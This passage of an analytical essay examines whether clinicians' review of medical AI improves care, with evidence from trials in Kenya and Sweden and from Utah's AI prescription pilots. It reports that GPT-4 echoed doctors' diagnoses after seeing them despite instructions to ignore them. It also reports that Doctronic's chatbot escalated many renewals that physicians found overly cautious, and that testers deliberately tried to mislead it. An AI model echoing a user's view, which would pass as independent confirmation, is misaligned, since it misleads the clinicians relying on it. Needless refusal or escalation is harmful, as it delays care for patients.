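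Even if judging first doesn't prevent errors, it leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the output. A hospital could compare those first judgements with the final ones and the biopsy results, and draw up the kind of table for its thyroid tool that Roser and colleagues made for Barrett's oesophagus. Judging first may also help clinicians keep their skills, though it takes some time.

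### Comparing notes with the AI

The most elaborate remedy makes the clinician and the AI compare their reasoning. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for this and tested it on 70 American doctors. The doctor and the AI each analysed a written case. The AI then drew up a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis, and the doctor could question it before giving a final answer. (One of the researchers is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Microsoft is a major investor in the company that makes GPT-4.)

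Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. Doctors who used only ordinary reference sources scored 75%. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors who used GPT-4 without this structure did not improve significantly, so the structure probably helped. But the trials took place at different times, and the later one had far fewer doctors who were new to generative AI.

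Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so their trial provides little evidence of how well doctors would catch them. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who worked with it, so going along with it was usually a good idea. When doctors gave their own answer first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. One doctor did notice that the AI had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F as having a fever, and the AI accepted the correction.

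The transcripts also showed that the AI was more likely to list the doctor's diagnoses if it had seen them first. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when the doctor went first, although the researchers had told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers. An AI that has seen the doctor's opinion may repeat it, and the doctor may take this for independent confirmation. A hospital could avoid this by having the software complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's and keep the result hidden until the doctor has finished.

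### What planted errors can show

Planting errors helps researchers because a good system may be wrong so rarely that a small study of ordinary use would contain only a handful of errors, and people might not know which outputs were wrong. If researchers also assign doctors to groups at random, they can be fairly sure that the wrong outputs caused the difference in scores.

Experiments that test whether doctors catch an AI system's errors can't establish how many patients come to harm in practice, because that also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a wrong output misleads a doctor 30% of the time. That would produce 150 mistaken decisions per 1,000 in an experiment where half the outputs are wrong, but 6 per 1,000 in a clinic where 2% are wrong.

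The 30% might not apply in the clinic either. Doctors who see an error in every second case have good reason to become suspicious, while those who haven't seen one for months may stop looking. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Real errors may cluster in difficult cases, where the doctor is least able to correct them.

Written cases leave out much of what protects patients in a clinic, where a doctor can repeat a test, phone a colleague or ask the patient to come back next week. They also leave out some of what endangers patients, such as a doctor being tired and running late. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. Its own experiment, in which an AI made suggestions aloud during simulated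 consultations, also produced signs of overreliance.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of real patients' cases in which software for interpreting electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in 25% of the cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots in 10%.

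## Does clinician review make care better?

A clinician who catches half of a system's errors can still make care worse by changing outputs that were right. When the system is usually right, the clinician has far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

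final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose a system gives the wrong output for 5% of patients, and a clinician corrects half of its errors but spoils 3% of its correct outputs. Among 1,000 patients, the system makes 50 errors. The clinician corrects 25 of them and introduces 28 or 29 new ones among the other 950 patients. Review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.35%, so the patients would have done slightly better without it.

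Review reduces the number of errors only if the clinician corrects more than they introduce:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

which rearranges to

*e* > *w* ÷ (*w* + *d*)

For this clinician, the threshold is 3 ÷ 53, or about 5.7%. The table shows how the same clinician would affect better and worse systems.

| System's error rate | Error rate after review | Share of correct outputs the clinician could spoil before review did harm |
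|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 5.35% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

The clinician removes more than a third of the worst system's errors but more than triples those of the best one.

Real clinicians would probably adapt to a better system. They may trust it more and so overrule fewer of its correct outputs, but they are then likely to miss more of its errors, and the errors that remain may be the hardest to see. A reviewer who accepts every output has no effect on care but still spends time on the review.

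The formula also weights all errors equally. If each error the clinician corrected were five times as harmful as each one they introduced, review of the 5% system would be well worth having, even though it increased the number of errors.

The assumption that clinicians turn 3% of correct outputs into errors is not pessimistic. In the laboratory study of Barrett's oesophagus, endoscopists ended up wrong in 19% of the cases the system had judged correctly, and right in only 36% of those it had judged wrongly. At those rates, they would be right more often than the system only if it were wrong in more than a third of cases, and it was wrong in 15%.

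### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Experiments on fixed cases can't show what happens to patients afterwards. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed patients at 16 clinics that the private network Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult.

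The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool based on the language model GPT-4o. The tool read the officer's notes during the consultation and showed suggestions with a green, yellow or red signal. Officers could ignore the suggestions.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or turning out to have a condition the officer had missed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI to one more, so the difference could be due to chance.

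The officers' records did improve. When experts examined 2,000 consultations, officers with the AI tool had about 1.7 times the odds of getting a better rating for their diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a better note doesn't prove that the officer reasoned better or treated the patient differently.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the tool raised when it classified something in the record as wrong or harmful. The panel rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was clinically unjustified in 716 cases.

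Even if all 195 cases of full agreement were among those 716, officers departed from the advice without good reason at least 521 times. At most 82 of those departures involved advice that the panel had not rated as safe and appropriate, so in at least 439 alerts an officer rejected some or all of a good suggestion without justification. The panel worked from records, so an officer may have had an unrecorded reason, such as a patient who could not pay for a test, but such reasons seem unlikely to explain most of these cases.

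The trial didn't test clinician review itself, because a clinician made the final decision in both groups. Any benefit would also have been hard to show. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from a low 2%, and Penda Health already audited its officers' work. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that 14 days may have been too short for some benefits to appear.

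### Fewer readings in Sweden

The MASAI trial comes closer to testing review, because it removed some of it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The researchers told radiologists to read the image before turning on the software's marks, although the radiologists could see the score from the start. For the riskiest 1%, the researchers told them to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, so the software came close to making the decision.

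Hernström and colleagues give these results for the whole trial (the last row subtracts cancers from recalls):

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 48,444 fewer readings than those in the other group and found 76 more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The 2026 results showed no sign that they had missed more cancers. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) in the AI group and 89 in the other group. They also counted 38 interval cancers in the AI group that were large or had spread locally by the time of diagnosis, compared with 48 in the other group. The trial was not designed to test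 these differences.

Dropping the second reading did no visible harm, partly because cancer is very rare among mammograms with low scores. A second radiologist reviews the first one's reading, and in these cases there was little to correct.

The trial can't show how much of the increase in detected cancers came from sorting the mammograms and how much from marking suspicious spots. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the detection of small invasive cancers as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, especially because the software did not increase detection of the lowest-grade early cancers, but only longer follow-up could confirm it.

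MASAI supports one human reading instead of two for most women, but it does not support removing human reading altogether. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past mammograms, found that an older version of one model gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version to 93.5%. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, about 13% of those cancers would have been missed with the older version and 6.5% with the newer one. The upgrade halved the share of cancers that a radiologist would be needed to find, but 6.5% is still a lot to miss.

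### Clinician, AI, or both?

Studies that compare clinicians using AI with clinicians working alone show whether AI helps clinicians. To find out whether clinicians improve on the AI's results, researchers must also test the AI alone, and many don't. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone.

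Most of the studies in the review favoured clinicians with AI, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Strong and colleagues also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which full complementarity, where clinician and AI together do better than either alone, was uncommon.

That fits a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered experiments in medicine and many other fields. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

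Newer comparisons with stronger systems have found much the same. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 Chinese physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases, some unaided, some with a reference search tool and some with an AI system. Twenty senior physicians had already listed what a good plan for each case should contain, without seeing the AI's output. Plans written with the AI scored 13 points higher out of 100 than unaided plans, and 5 points higher than plans written with the search tool. The AI's own plans were shorter but scored 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help.

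| Task | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases with GPT-4, reported by Sánchez | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Judging videos of Barrett's oesophagus | 69% | 74% | 85% |
| Planning lung cancer treatment, Wang and colleagues | 53 points | 66 points | about 85 points |

In all three studies, clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone. They did better than unaided clinicians on the videos and the treatment plans, but the two-point difference on the written cases could easily be due to chance. The lung cancer figures need some caution because several of the researchers work for the company that developed the system. The score also measured how fully a written plan covered the experts' requirements, and a physician may do something that the plan leaves out. In addition, the plans scored for the AI alone were not the ones the physicians had seen.

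A more general reason for caution is that the clinicians in these studies had almost no information that the AI lacked, and they could not examine the patient or order another test. These conditions match the work of a radiologist reading a routine scan from a worklist reasonably well, but they poorly represent an endocrinologist seeing a patient in person.

### Do clinicians lose their skills?

Review also depends on clinicians staying good at the task. Deskilling, the loss of a clinician's ability through reliance on a system, would lower *d* over time. If the clinician in the first table corrected only a quarter of the errors made by the system with a 10% error rate, instead of half, the final error rate would rise from 7.7% to 10.2%, slightly higher than without review.

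The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so hospitals track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in Poland before and after endoscopists there began using AI regularly.

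The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The Hospitalist reports that the study compared 795 colonoscopies before with 648 after, and that the rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

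Lost skill is only one possible explanation for the decline. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after it was introduced may have differed from those seen before. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Staffing, workload or equipment may also have changed. Or the endoscopists may have grown used to the AI's prompts and looked less carefully without them. That would be a bad habit rather than a lost ability, and easier to reverse. Missed adenomas would harm patients either way, but a hospital would need a different remedy.

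A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured how often each endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

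| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse following the period with AI than before it.

The trial has a better design because it followed the same people through all three periods, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The uncertainty range for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it couldn't show any decline in detecting those. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

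AI may affect trainees differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on their own than doctors trained without it, but the study included only six people. For now, deskilling is a reasonable worry, but only one study supports it. A hospital could check for it cheaply by switching the software off for a random sample of colonoscopies and comparing detection rates over the years.

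### The case for dropping routine review

Clinician review is hardest to defend when a system is more accurate than the clinician, both have the same information, and clinicians are scarce. The clinician will then probably introduce more errors than they correct, and will spend time that other patients need. If a reading takes one minute, the radiologists in the MASAI trial saved about 800 hours.

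Some tasks are already done without specialist review. Sánchez describes an older trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% with no specialist checking its results. A specialist's review might have improved those figures, but the test is meant to reach people who would not otherwise see a specialist.

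Bad review can also do harm that its error rate doesn't measure. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. A hospital that believes its doctors are catching errors has less reason to test the software, monitor it or pay for something safer.

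### The case for keeping it

Defenders of review can accept the arithmetic and still object that it measures the wrong thing. The formula assumes that each output is either right or wrong, and that any departure from a right one is a mistake. Suppose the thyroid tool correctly identifies a small, slow-growing cancer in an 88-year-old woman, and she decides against a biopsy after talking to her endocrinologist. A study that scored decisions against laboratory results would count this as a case where the clinician wrongly overrode a correct output. But her choice is reasonable, and the tool shouldn't make it for her, however accurate it is.

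Clinicians may also know things that the system doesn't, as in the chemotherapy case. An officer in Nairobi may know that a patient can't come back for a second test. A clinician who overrode the system only for reasons like this would rarely replace a correct output with a wrong one, and could improve on even a very accurate system. This is a reason for clinicians to review outputs by asking what the system could not have known instead of repeating its work.

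Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things people may do for an AI system: take over when it fails, detect its errors, and work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. The comparisons above mostly test the third, which is the most demanding. A clinician who fails that test might still prevent a disaster when the system breaks.

How much this helps depends on how often systems fail. Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time on normal days and 60% of the time on bad days. The clinician from the first example would raise the error rate to 3.9% on a normal day and cut it to 31% on a bad one. Review would reduce errors overall only if more than about one day in sixteen were bad. A hospital with a system that unreliable should fix it or switch it off. For rarer failures, regular checks on a sample of results would probably protect patients better than a tired doctor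 approving every output, particularly since people are slow to notice a decline.

Someone still has to act on those checks. An opinion column in Infobae, an Argentine news site, distinguishes three powers that hospitals tend to treat as one: departing from a recommendation for one patient, suspending the system, and allowing it back into use. A doctor who reviews outputs one at a time normally has only the first. The column proposes that hospitals rehearse all three before adopting a tool, using correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

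Several of the best reasons for keeping clinicians involved are not reasons for them to approve every output. Consent requires a conversation before treatment, whether or not anyone rechecks the scan, and a clinician would have that conversation before chemotherapy or a biopsy anyway. Stopping a faulty system requires records and authority. For software that sorts routine images, a hospital could provide both and still drop some of the routine review, ideally in stages and while comparing the results.

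The power to stop a system is also of little use if nobody can do the work without it. If the Swedish hospitals had switched off their software and gone back to double reading, they would have needed radiologists for about 48,000 more readings, and those radiologists would have had to read as well without the software as they did before it arrived.

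## Should an AI system ever act before a clinician has approved?

In the Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. But some American systems may give a patient a result or a prescription before any clinician has seen it.

### The precedent in eye screening

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a test for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye that can eventually blind people with diabetes. It was the first device the FDA had allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Abràmoff founded the company that makes it, now called Digital Diagnostics.

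Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR in the 900-person trial mentioned earlier, at 10 American primary care practices. Clinic staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. A specialist reading centre graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with complete results, the test missed 25 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and needlessly referred 65 of the other 621.

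On its own, the test can only refer the patient to an eye specialist or recommend another screening in 12 months. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor to assess, and it doesn't prescribe anything or look for other eye diseases. A specialist will correct a needless referral. A missed case is worse, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have had no eye examination that year.

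Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for wrong results when a clinic uses the test as intended, and it carries malpractice insurance. That seems fair, since a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph has no way to check the result. Liability also gives the company a reason not to claim more for the test than the trial supports.

### Utah's staged pilots

Utah has moved from AI screening to AI prescribing. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules so that a company can test an AI product. Doctronic, whose pilot the state announced in January 2026, uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Legion Health also renews prescriptions. Nolla Health's app, which began on October 5, 2026, goes further by writing first prescriptions for acne.

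All three start by requiring review before the AI acts, then relax that requirement. The stages below come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026; the signed version is still titled a draft), that office's summary of the Legion pilot, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

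| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician checks each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A physician checks each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| A physician checks a sample afterwards | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

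Press accounts of the second stage of Doctronic's pilot conflict with its agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal in that stage, with sampling starting later. Reports also give the number of drugs as 190 or 191, while the list attached to the agreement has 192 entries.

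The state has since changed both. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to the second stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The original rule was much weaker because, with 250 patients and 192 drugs, physicians might have checked only one or two renewals of a typical drug before the chatbot could renew it alone.

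The office also removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. The state had promised that the AI would not handle addictive substances, so it is odd that butalbital, which can cause dependence, was ever on the list.

### How a renewal works

A patient who wants a renewal from Doctronic first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares this with records of dispensed prescriptions held by the Surescripts network. The chatbot then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due.

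The system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days if the answers fit its guidelines. Otherwise it sends the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and it doesn't handle controlled substances. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to one.

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was its own staff's study of 500 urgent care consultations, not renewals. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic gave regulators both figures, though *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, mentions only the second. The plans nearly always matched even when the diagnoses didn't, so the standard for a match must have been fairly loose.

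### Five months of renewals

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. At the published rates, 1,000 requests would divide like this:

| AI's output | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 (91%) | 65 (9%), wanting more information |
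| Escalate (280) | 193 (69%) | 87 (31%), finding it overly cautious |

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The office has started an independent review.

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. As a result, 97% of the renewals the AI recommended were accepted by at least one physician. This way of counting favors the system, because a renewal counts as appropriate if either physician approves it. The second physician apparently didn't review the cases that the first approved, and might have objected to some of them.

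In *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical licensing board, Utah officials say that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is fair, but agreement is a poor measure of safety here because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a doctor stops a man's blood pressure drug after he faints, but the pharmacy network still shows an active prescription. If he doesn't mention the change, the chatbot may recommend a renewal and the reviewer may agree, and their agreement would count as a success.

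Finding such errors would require reviewing the man's full medical record or following him for a few months. A better study would compare hospital visits and abnormal blood tests among Doctronic's patients with those among similar patients whose own doctors renewed their prescriptions.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the system found weaknesses that the office thinks pose little danger to ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

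The 87 needless escalations will also lead to a dispute. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. The office welcomes the caution for now and says it isn't rushing to reduce it. Approving more renewals would spare some patients a wait, but the system could also approve some of the 193 requests that did need a physician.

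### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, having learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. For example, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

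The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) notes that the letter didn't disclose the professionals' overall conclusions. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had already said he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

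The state's answer addresses the immediate danger but not the board's larger concern. Prior review protects patients during the first stage, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can remove that review. The American College of Physicians has taken a more useful position, opposing any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe.

However, the board compared the chatbot with medicine at its best. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy observes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a covering doctor often approves a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can also dispense an emergency refill without the doctor's approval. The office concedes that these comparisons have limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a long medical record is most informative in chronic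 illness.

The memo proposed that Doctronic ask patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, though patients could decline both. It also proposed that people taking certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician at about 90 days. The office thought letting patients decline was acceptable partly because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. That reason isn't convincing because, by the memo's own account, kidney tests are relevant to metformin and some blood pressure drugs, and Doctronic can renew both.

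The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company claimed it couldn't be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. This was nearly the opposite of Digital Diagnostics' approach. Utah now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry suitable insurance or insure themselves.

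Some early criticism of Utah's program is out of date. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a March commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, criticized the lack of plans for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. The state has since published results and arranged an outside evaluation. It also formed a working group with the licensing board.

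The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025, and the company needs the office's approval to extend it.

### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's app, unlike Doctronic's, assesses patients whom no clinician has diagnosed. Patients answer medical questions and scan their faces. The software scores the acne, chooses from eight creams and gels, and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. The pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that it excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

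The licensing board was more involved this time. Nolla met with the board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews.

Prescribing an acne treatment is a harder decision than renewing a drug, but the treatments are much milder. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, whereas Doctronic's renewal list includes apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. A wrong acne prescription could still do harm if the patient has some other skin disease and delays seeing a doctor.

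Nolla must reach 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians. Legion must exceed 98% in the first stage and 99% in the second. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no figure, and its 91% would fall below both other companies' thresholds. The companies may count disagreements differently, which is a reason for the state to set a common measure.

One hundred patients is also a small sample. If Nolla's system agreed with physicians 93% of the time, it would reach 95% by chance in about 29% of such trials. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the company found more than 96% agreement in internal tests. The agreement rate also does not distinguish between a physician preferring a different gel and a physician noticing that the patient was pregnant.

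### What staged review can detect

A clean record over a few hundred patients rules out only fairly common dangers. If a system causes a serious event in a proportion *p* of patients, and the events are independent, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians often treat a rate as compatible with a clean record if, at that rate, a clean record would occur at least 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest such rate, roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

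| Patients with no serious event | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 250 | About 1.2% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

If no serious event occurs among Doctronic's first 250 patients, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would lead to about 1,200 serious events. The real rate may be far lower, but a first stage of 250 patients is too small to show that.

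Even these figures hold only if someone notices the event. A physician who reviews a 90-day renewal on the day the patient requests it can't know that the patient will have a bleed two months later.

Sampling has a different weakness. Imagine that one renewal in 500 contains a dangerous error, and that physicians check a random 100 of the 1,000 renewals in a month. The chance that they find at least one error is

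1 − (499 ÷ 500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If the reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one error falls to about 10%. Even with perfect reviewers, the programme would need about 15 months of such checks for a 95% chance of finding one, and by then the system would have made about 30 errors.

Random samples are better at revealing common faults than rare ones, and they give a fair estimate of the overall error rate. To find rare errors, physicians should also check all of the riskiest cases. If 50 of a month's 1,000 prescription renewals were for blood thinners, physicians could read all 50 and a random 50 of the others, which would take about as much work as reading a random sample of 100.

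### Access, cost and consent

The benefits for access and price could be considerable. The office cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. According to Nolla's figures in KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, the average wait for a dermatologist is 61 days, and 11 counties have none. Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch.

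Supporters also point to the estimated 125,000 Americans who die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. The chatbot could help only some of these people. Matt Pavelle, another of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that figure includes people who can't afford the drug.

More importantly, patients can get much of this benefit even if physicians still approve each prescription. Someone who waits two hours for a remote physician to approve an acne cream has avoided a 61-day wait. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla already has clinicians available around the clock. Dropping prior review would save the last few hours and the physician's time. Those savings could matter a great deal if millions of people used such services, but they are smaller than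 the benefit companies usually advertise.

Consent should cover when a physician reviews a prescription, as well as the use of AI. Before Doctronic's chatbot handles a request, patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with generative AI and be told how the company will use their data and where to complain. The agreement's list of disclosures doesn't include whether a physician will check the prescription before it goes out. Every prescription also carries a physician's name, even if that physician never saw it, so a patient could easily assume that the physician had reviewed it. Telling patients "No doctor will look at this before you collect it" would fix this.

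### When could review come afterwards?

A calculation shows what the state would need to know. Let *e* be the share of prescriptions with a harmful error, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer would catch, and *H* the harm each error does if nobody intervenes. Let *k* be the share of that harm that happens before a later review can stop it, and *B* the average benefit per patient of not waiting for approval, including the value of the physician's time.

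Prior review prevents harm of *e* × *d* × *H* per patient. Checking every prescription afterwards prevents only the part that hasn't happened yet, so it is better than prior review when

*B* > *e* × *d* × *H* × *k*

If physicians check only a share *s* of prescriptions afterwards, they also miss errors outside the sample, and the condition becomes

*B* > *e* × *d* × *H* × [1 − *s*(1 − *k*)]

In a hypothetical example, a cream has 2 harmful errors per 1,000 prescriptions. Each error does 20 units of harm and reviewers catch half of them, so prior review prevents 20 units of harm per 1,000 prescriptions. Removing the wait is worth 10 units. The side effects mostly stop when the patient stops using the cream, so *k* is 0.1. Checking every prescription afterwards instead would then allow only 2 extra units of harm, well below the 10 gained. For a drug whose harm is harder to undo, with a *k*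 of 0.8, it would allow 16 extra units, so prior review should stay.

For the same cream, checking a 10% sample would allow 18.2 extra units. Moving from full retrospective review to sampling therefore does much more damage than moving from prior to retrospective review. Sampling would be justified only if harmful errors occurred in fewer than about 1.1 per 1,000 patients, and showing that would take about 2,700 patients without a harmful error. Nolla's physicians will have checked 500 patients when sampling begins.

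Retrospective review is therefore easiest to defend when a mistake causes harm slowly and a physician can reach the patient in time to stop it. Waiting for approval must also leave patients worse off in some way, and independent evidence must show that errors are rare for that particular drug. Acne creams may well qualify if the early results are good. Among Doctronic's drugs, the case is much stronger for an allergy tablet than for apixaban, so the state was right to judge each group of drugs separately.

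The arrangement also has to be reversible. Utah can cancel a pilot at any time, but Doctronic's agreement sets no error rate at which physicians would automatically go back to approving renewals in advance. The state should set one for each group of drugs before that group reaches the second stage, when Doctronic will have less reason to want one.

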